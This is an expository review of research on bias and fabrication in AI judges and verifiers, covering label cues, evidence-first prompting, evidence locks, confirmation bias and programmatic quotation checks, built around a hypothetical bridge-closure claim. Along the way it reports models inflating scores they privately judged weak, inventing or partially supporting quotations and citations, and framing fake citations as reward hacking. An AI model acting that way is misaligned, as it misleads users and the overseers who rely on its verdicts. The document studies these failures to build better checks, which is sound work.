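What a model learned in training can still bias its judgment when a cue is hidden. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how persuasive 27,756 arguments were on different sides of subjective, harmful and false claims. The models scored bare assertions that agreed with their training higher than well-made arguments that contradicted it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88% of the failures, the models identified an argument as weak but raised its score anyway.

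Zahraei and colleagues report on their project page that training a model on facts about a fictional character produced the same bias, which is good evidence that learned beliefs can cause it. They identify direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as the stage that amplifies the bias most. The bias also appeared in essay scoring, debate judging and fact-checking.

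A model asked whether a claim is true should use these beliefs, since much of what it knows will be correct. But a model asked whether a particular source supports a claim should judge by what the source says. If its training data described the Harrow Street bridge as closed to everyone until 1979, it might accept the claim that no cars crossed, although the source says otherwise. A new session would not help, because the model would start it with the same belief.

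## Making a model record its evidence before it gives a verdict

Making a model write down its evidence before its verdict might weaken the effect of a belief it learned in training or a guess it forms as it reads. Leaving a cue out of the prompt doesn't remove either. Someone can also compare the written evidence with the source.

### Early attempts

In 2023, the usual prompt for an LLM judge asked for two scores on the first line and an explanation underneath. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) argued that an explanation written after a score cannot support it, and put the explanation first. The judges decided which of two chatbots had answered a question better, or declared a tie. On 80 questions, GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human raters rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, a gain of about three questions, and ChatGPT's rose from 44.4% to 52.6%.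 Under the old prompt, swapping the two chatbots' answers changed GPT-4's result in 46.3% of cases and ChatGPT's in 82.5%, so the judges' sensitivity to answer order was a bigger problem than giving scores before explanations.

*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) reports that a Claude model correctly judged whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 when it reasoned first, but got it wrong when it had to start with the answer. Most current models reason before they write any of the visible reply, so telling them which to write first now makes less difference.

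*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to writing. A model copied relevant passages from its sources, and a program searched the sources for each passage and dropped any it couldn't find. The model then wrote its text one sentence at a time, each from its own set of passages. When the system answered questions, human raters judged 94.4% of its sentences fully supported by the passages, against 87.6% for a system that cited whole documents as it wrote. For summaries it scored lower than the other system, 79.9% against 89.3%. Its sentences were faster to check in both tasks, and took less than half the time for summaries. The search kept invented passages out of the writing stage, but the model could still add details that its passages did not contain.

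### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues' evidence lock is part of a procedure they call Proof-Before-Preference. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, quoting the exact words each note is based on. The lock then freezes the notes, and the judge uses only these to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion. The summary with the higher total wins.

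They compared this with a direct verdict followed by a short explanation, and with a structured prompt that lists the four criteria. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small. Each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under several conditions:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- Truth: labels say that a language model wrote one summary and an older program, which copies sentences from the document, produced the other.
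- Flip: the same labels, swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carries no information.
- Reveal-After: the judge gives a verdict with the swapped labels, then sees them corrected.

In most experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, so any preference for one side should have come from the labels. One of the labels was therefore false even in the Truth condition.

The goal is what the team calls cue invariance. If X is the text and C the cue, the judge's ranking r should satisfy

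P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

To measure departures from this, they compare each labelled condition with the Blind one. The label-directed shift is the increase, if any, in the verdict that the label favours:

shift = max(0, P(favoured verdict | labels) − P(favoured verdict | no labels))

When Gemma-2-9B gave direct verdicts, it chose summary 1 in 54% of pairs without labels and in 100% when the Truth labels credited summary 1 to a language model, a shift of 0.46. With the lock, it chose summary 1 in 3.4% of pairs without labels and 3.9% with them, a shift of 0.005.

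The team's main measure, label anchoring, divides this shift by all the increases, including those towards the other summary and towards ties:

anchoring = shift / (shift + increase for the other summary + increase in ties)

This ratio doesn't reflect how far a judge's verdicts move. If all the movement is towards the label, the judge scores 1 whether the shift is half a percentage point or 46 points. The plain shift is more informative.

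Two other measures concern balance and stability. If p is the share of non-tied verdicts that favour summary 1, and t is the share of ties, then

imbalance = |2p − 1| × (1 − t)

revision rate = P(verdict after the correction ≠ verdict before it)

The table gives the range across the five judges.

| | Direct verdict | Structured prompt | Evidence lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
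| Ties with swapped labels | 0% | 7–21% | 82–92% |
| Verdicts changed after the correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |

The team also measured how much an explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector and calculated drift as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 is hard to believe, because the vectors would have to point in largely opposite directions. Another test, in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, gave more plausible drift figures of 0.08 to 0.11 with the lock, 0.14 to 0.18 for direct verdicts and 0.22 to 0.28 for the structured prompt.

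### Why the locked verdicts changed so little

Ties account for part of the result. Two people who each compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 ties, so a tie was usually the right answer. But a judge that always answered "tie" would also have had no shift, no imbalance and no revisions. Adding up whole-number scores also makes ties likely. With the lock and the swapped labels, Llama-3.1-8B chose one summary over the other in only 83 of 1,000 pairs. It changed about 50 verdicts after the correction, so it may have changed more than half of those 83 preferences.

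Allowing ties was not enough by itself, though. Judges with the structured prompt called most pairs ties when there were no labels, but dropped most of those ties when labels were added. The direct judges never called a tie, although the printed prompt allowed it.

The direct judges were also probably not following the labels, because swapping the labels did not swap their preferences. All five still favoured summary 1, and for three of them the split did not change at all. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in every pair under both sets of labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the swapped labels were corrected. In those cases it abandoned summary 1, which it always chose when it saw the correct labels from the start. The judges may have taken a correction as a sign that their answer was wrong. If so, the fall from 76–85% to 5–22% shows that a locked judge is less likely to change its verdict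 after a correction, which is useful, but it reveals little about whether labels bias the judge's reading of the evidence.

The judge could still see the labels while it gathered that evidence, because the printed prompt for the locked notes includes a label beside each summary. A judge could therefore select quotations that suit the label and then lock them. It could also write fair notes and still let a cue change its verdict. Brown and colleagues saw this when a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 database rows and then failed it, scoring the work 0.70 instead of 0.99.

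The comparison with the structured prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of the lock. Tapwal and colleagues describe that prompt as asking for notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed version asks for the verdict and then an explanation, so the locked judge differed from it in output order too.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but this matters less than the design of the prompts, because with 1,000 pairs for each judge, chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference in revision rates. A more serious omission for anyone interested in fabrication is that Tapwal and colleagues do not report checking the quotations in the notes against the documents. A judge could have invented a quotation, locked it, and scored from it consistently.

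### When the notes replace the source

*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) reports a larger experiment on stronger models, in which a lock did harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 compared pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In the standard version, the judge explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. In the structured version, it also had to list criteria and exact evidence. In the locked version, one call wrote the evidence without naming a winner, and a second call gave the verdict from that record, without seeing the question or the answers. A final version also used a lock, but the model wrote its notes on each answer separately, without seeing the other.

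| | Claude's agreement with people | GPT-5's agreement with people | Claude's unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 2.0% |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 2.5% |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 1.9% |
| Separate locks | 67.3% | 69.2% | 2.7% |

The lock also made the judges less consistent. Swapping the two answers changed 18.9% of Claude's verdicts with the lock and 10.9% without it. The lock also more than tripled the text Claude had to write. Asking for evidence made little difference by itself; the losses appeared when the final call could see only that evidence. In 73.4% of standard judgements and 65.2% of locked ones, Claude's explanation mentioned the consideration that people had treated as decisive, so the notes probably omitted some of these considerations.

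These results don't contradict those of Tapwal and colleagues, because the two experiments reward different behaviour. In Singh's data people always preferred one answer, so every tie counted as an error, and a lock that produced more ties would lower agreement for that reason alone. Singh also planted no misleading cue, so the experiment could detect a loss of accuracy from the lock but not the benefit it is meant to provide. But the experiment gives a good reason to leave the source available at the end, since a judge that can no longer see it cannot repair incomplete notes. Fingerprint examiners under LSU keep the latent print in front of them throughout.

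### Looking for evidence against the verdict

If a verifier has looked only for evidence that fits its first guess, locking the evidence record will preserve that one-sided selection.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested whether models search in this way, using a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the rule they follow by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can reveal that the rule is merely "increasing numbers". (If the true rule were narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess could refute it, so this kind of test is not always a mistake. Most of the rules in the experiment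 were broad.)

Eight models played 80 games each, with up to 45 tests per game. Three of them played both with and without extended reasoning, making eleven set-ups. In every set-up, the model ran fewer tests that contradicted its current guess than tests that agreed with it. The ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and models generally found the rule more often in set-ups with higher ratios.

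Two instructions that psychologists had developed for people helped some of the models. Under Think-in-Opposites, the player takes one property of the last triple and tries its opposite. Under Dual-Goal, the player looks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. The paper's headline gain, from 42% to 56% of rules found, matches the average for the six set-ups with extended reasoning. The other five show a different pattern in averages calculated from the reported results.

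| | No instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extended reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Better testing only partly explains success. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% while its ratio of contradicting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

The team also trained two Qwen3 models on their own games played under Think-in-Opposites. After training, the models played better even without the instruction, and they improved on a different puzzle, which involved working out which objects switch on a machine. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the researchers told the models when an answer was wrong and allowed five more attempts. The smaller model eventually solved 60% of the problems, up from 33% before the training. The larger model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could have been chance.

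A verifier reading about the Harrow Street bridge gets no such feedback. If it leans towards "supported", it may record only the sentence about the reopening. An instruction modelled on Think-in-Opposites would make it look for any mention of a vehicle crossing between 1974 and 1979. Whether this would produce fairer notes is unknown, because Jhaveri and colleagues ran their tests on puzzles and maths, not on checking claims against documents.

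### What a program can check

Some checks work whether the model writes its evidence or its verdict first. A program can search the source for a quotation, or run code to see whether a crash that the verifier reported happens. A proof checker, such as the one for the formal language Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, however sure the model was of the theorem beforehand. Each check has limits. For example, a verifier can choose tests that the code passes and leave out those it would fail, and a valid formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one the user meant.

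Matching quotations is harder than it sounds, because models change punctuation and leave words out. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a system that checks whether earlier research undermines a paper's claim to be new. It breaks the quotation and the source into words and computes

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching words and T the total in both texts. A quotation passes if its confidence score is above 0.6, and if the system finds no verified quotation for a refutation, it automatically withdraws the refutation. That rule prevents an invented quotation from sinking a paper, but a loose match can let through a changed one. "Cars stopped using the bridge during the repairs" shares seven of its eight words with the real sentence about Harrow Street. Compared with that sentence alone, it has a similarity of 14/16, or 0.875, although it says the opposite.

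Allowing an ellipsis is risky too. "In 1974 the city closed the Harrow Street bridge … after inspectors found rust in two cables" contains only words from the source, in the right order, but it omits "to lorries" and so suggests that the bridge was closed to all traffic.

Strong models now rarely misquote a source they are given. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 medical questions, supplied the relevant sections of clinical guidelines, and required an exact quotation for every claim. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, compared with 69% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

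But a real quotation often supports only part of the claim beside it. Opus 5 attached a real quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but another model, whose reliability as a judge of support had been confirmed against human raters' labels, found only 37.1% of the claims fully supported. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. When the researchers searched the sections Opus 5 had read for better quotations, the supported share rose to 85.1%, so the model had mainly failed to quote enough. A program that matches strings would have missed nearly all of these failures. The judging model was given only the question, the claim and its quotations, so it would also have missed any sentence elsewhere in the guideline that counted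 against the claim.

Checking whether a reference exists is harder still, because the program has to search the world's publications instead of one document. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic checking agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It could not tell an invented work from one missing from its databases, so a model with web search reviewed the 31,980 citations that had failed the automatic check.

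None of this shows whether the evidence affected the verdict. To test that, a program can alter the evidence and run the model again. *Cited but Unused* (2026) took a value that a model had reported, changed it in the supplied text, and checked which value the model then gave. This tests for answers produced without the source, unlike Wallat and colleagues' planted words, which test for citations attached without support. Depending on the model and the question set, 1.2% to 15.7% of answers seemed not to come from the supplied text. Before the researchers fixed a leak in the test, the estimates were mostly between 12% and 22%. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the supporting evidence and found that fact-checking models often kept their verdicts. The models may already have known the right answer. The study proposes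 training them to change a verdict when its support is removed.

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built several of these checks into Sauron, a verifier that grades the work of AI agents, in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. One model investigates the agent's files and record of actions, and submits each finding as a claim, a type of evidence and a location. If the claim is exact, such as a stored savings goal of $20,000, a program compares it with the value at that location. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model judges it from only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron returns rejected findings with a reason, and accepts a verdict only when verified findings support it.

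On 2,586 criteria that people had graded, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best rival. F1 here combines the share of unmet criteria a system caught with the share of its objections that were right. Sauron also caught 97% of the faults that researchers planted in other tasks, and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Part of its lead on the graded criteria may come from having access to the agent's record of actions, which the best rival lacked, but in the test with planted faults, rivals given the full record still did worse. Sauron's checks establish that each finding is real and that the findings support the verdict, but they don't guarantee that the investigator looked for evidence against it.

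### The bridge claim, step by step

A pipeline could use all four parts of LSU (withholding, ordering, recording and restricting changes) to check the Harrow Street claim that no cars crossed between 1974 and 1979. Suppose the claim comes with a historian's name and an earlier reviewer's verdict of "supported".

| Step | Part of LSU | What happens | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding | A program removes the historian's name and the earlier verdict | Several experiments show that such cues change verdicts |
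| 2 | Ordering | The verifier sees the source and a neutral question, "Who could use the bridge, and when?", before it sees the claim | Similar steps exist, but nobody has measured their effect on invented quotations |
| 3 | Recording | The verifier copies out every relevant sentence and rates its confidence in each note; a program matches the quotations | Zhang and colleagues tested the matching of medical quotations, and Sanayei and colleagues a full system of checked findings; the confidence ratings are untested here |
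| 4 | Ordering | The verifier sees the claim, looks for evidence on both sides with the source still open, and gives a verdict | Jhaveri and colleagues tested the search for contrary evidence in puzzles; Singh found that removing the source did harm |
| 5 | Restricting changes | The verifier can add notes, marked as late, but cannot delete any; overturning a confident note triggers a blind review | Tapwal and colleagues and Singh tested complete locks, not this partial one |
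| 6 | Ordering | The verifier sees the earlier verdict and must record any change of mind | Tapwal and colleagues corrected labels after a verdict; Liu and Gao showed a tool's notes after a first audit |

At step 3, the verifier should record that the city banned lorries, that cars kept using the bridge, and that the bridge reopened to all traffic in 1979. If the verifier also invents the line about vehicles above three tonnes, the program will find no match and return that line. At step 4, the verifier should answer "refuted". If it switches to "supported" at step 6, its note about cars will still be there, so a reader can see that the verdict no longer fits the evidence.

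Step 2 is the hardest to get right. In fingerprint work, the latent print and the suspect's print are separate objects, and an examiner can mark up one without seeing the other. The verifier, however, needs the claim to know which parts of a long source matter, so the claim is both the thing to be compared with the source and the guide to what to look for. A person or another model has to turn the claim into a question that doesn't reveal it. "Did any cars cross before 1979?" would almost restate the claim, while "What does the source say about the bridge?" would produce pages of notes if the source were a book. Rosset and colleagues' verifier avoids the problem because its criteria come from the user's task, which exists before the agent's work does. Many fact-checking jobs have no earlier task that could supply the criteria.

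Sauron comes closest to the whole pipeline, but it does not withhold the conclusion it is checking, because its input includes the agent's final report, such as "Done—report updated".

### Fabrication rates under the two orders

The most direct test of evidence-first checking would give a model the same claims and sources twice, asking for the evidence first in one run and the verdict first in the other, and count the fabricated quotations in each. No one appears to have published this test, though a few studies come close.

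*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared systems that cite as they write with systems that add citations to a finished draft. Human raters found hallucinated citations in 41% of outputs from the first group and 37% from the second, so adding citations afterwards was slightly better, if anything. But the two groups used different methods, the raters counted a real source as hallucinated if it was outside the reference collection, and the systems were finding sources for text rather than reaching verdicts.

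Singh's figures for unsupported claims concern verdicts, but all four versions put the reasoning before the verdict. The figures for the lock (1.9%) and the standard version (2.0%) are too close to tell apart. A model assigned the labels behind these figures by comparing Claude's explanations with people's stated reasons, so the figures are not a count of false quotations. Devasier asked three models for both orders, reasoning first and verdict first, but reported only accuracy, which barely changed.

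The missing experiment would need to be fairly large, because strong models now rarely invent quotations when they have the source. If 2% of verdict-first outputs contained an invented quotation, and putting the evidence first halved that rate, a researcher would need about 2,300 outputs in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Singh collected 3,000 judgements from each judge for every version tested.
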